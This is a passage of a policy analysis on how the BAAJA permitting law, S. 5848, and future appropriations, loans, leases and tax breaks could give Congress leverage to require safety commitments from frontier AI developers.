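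BAAJA weakens two tools that a future bargain could have used: delay and the power to revoke permits. If opponents can no longer get a court to stop a project over a flawed federal review, developers have less reason to offer them anything. This matters most for power lines, pipelines and data centers on federal land, since BAAJA does not stop a town from rejecting a project under its own zoning rules. The law is also meant to protect permits from changes of administration, which would make it harder for a president to revoke a company's permit for breaking a safety commitment.

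S. 5848 gave members another chance to demand conditions. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent, so a single senator could have objected and demanded something in exchange. In the House, the fast procedure does not allow floor amendments, but just over a third of the members voting can defeat the bill. If they do, anyone who wants the exemption will have to ask the next Congress for it.

### What developers still need from Congress

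Faster procedures will not help much if agencies lack the staff to carry them out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must authorize and then appropriate enough money to rebuild the agencies' capacity. Congress appropriates money every year, so members who want something from developers will have repeated chances to ask for it. Chellie Pingree, the likely chair of the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department, may be one of them. This money goes to agencies, not companies, but Congress could, for instance, tell an agency to use part of it to prioritize projects whose developers accept model tests.

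Developers may also want federal loans, federal land and new tax breaks, which are easier to tie to a particular company's behavior than a general permitting law. Congress could write safety terms into a new tax break or tell agencies to include them in every loan and lease.

AI companies want relief from differing state AI laws more than they want help with construction, and many would also welcome clear federal rules on releasing models after the improvised restrictions of June 2026. BAAJA provided neither the relief nor the rules. Congress could offer both in exchange for safety duties, without going through FERC. Those duties would apply to every frontier developer, including those that build on private land with their own power.
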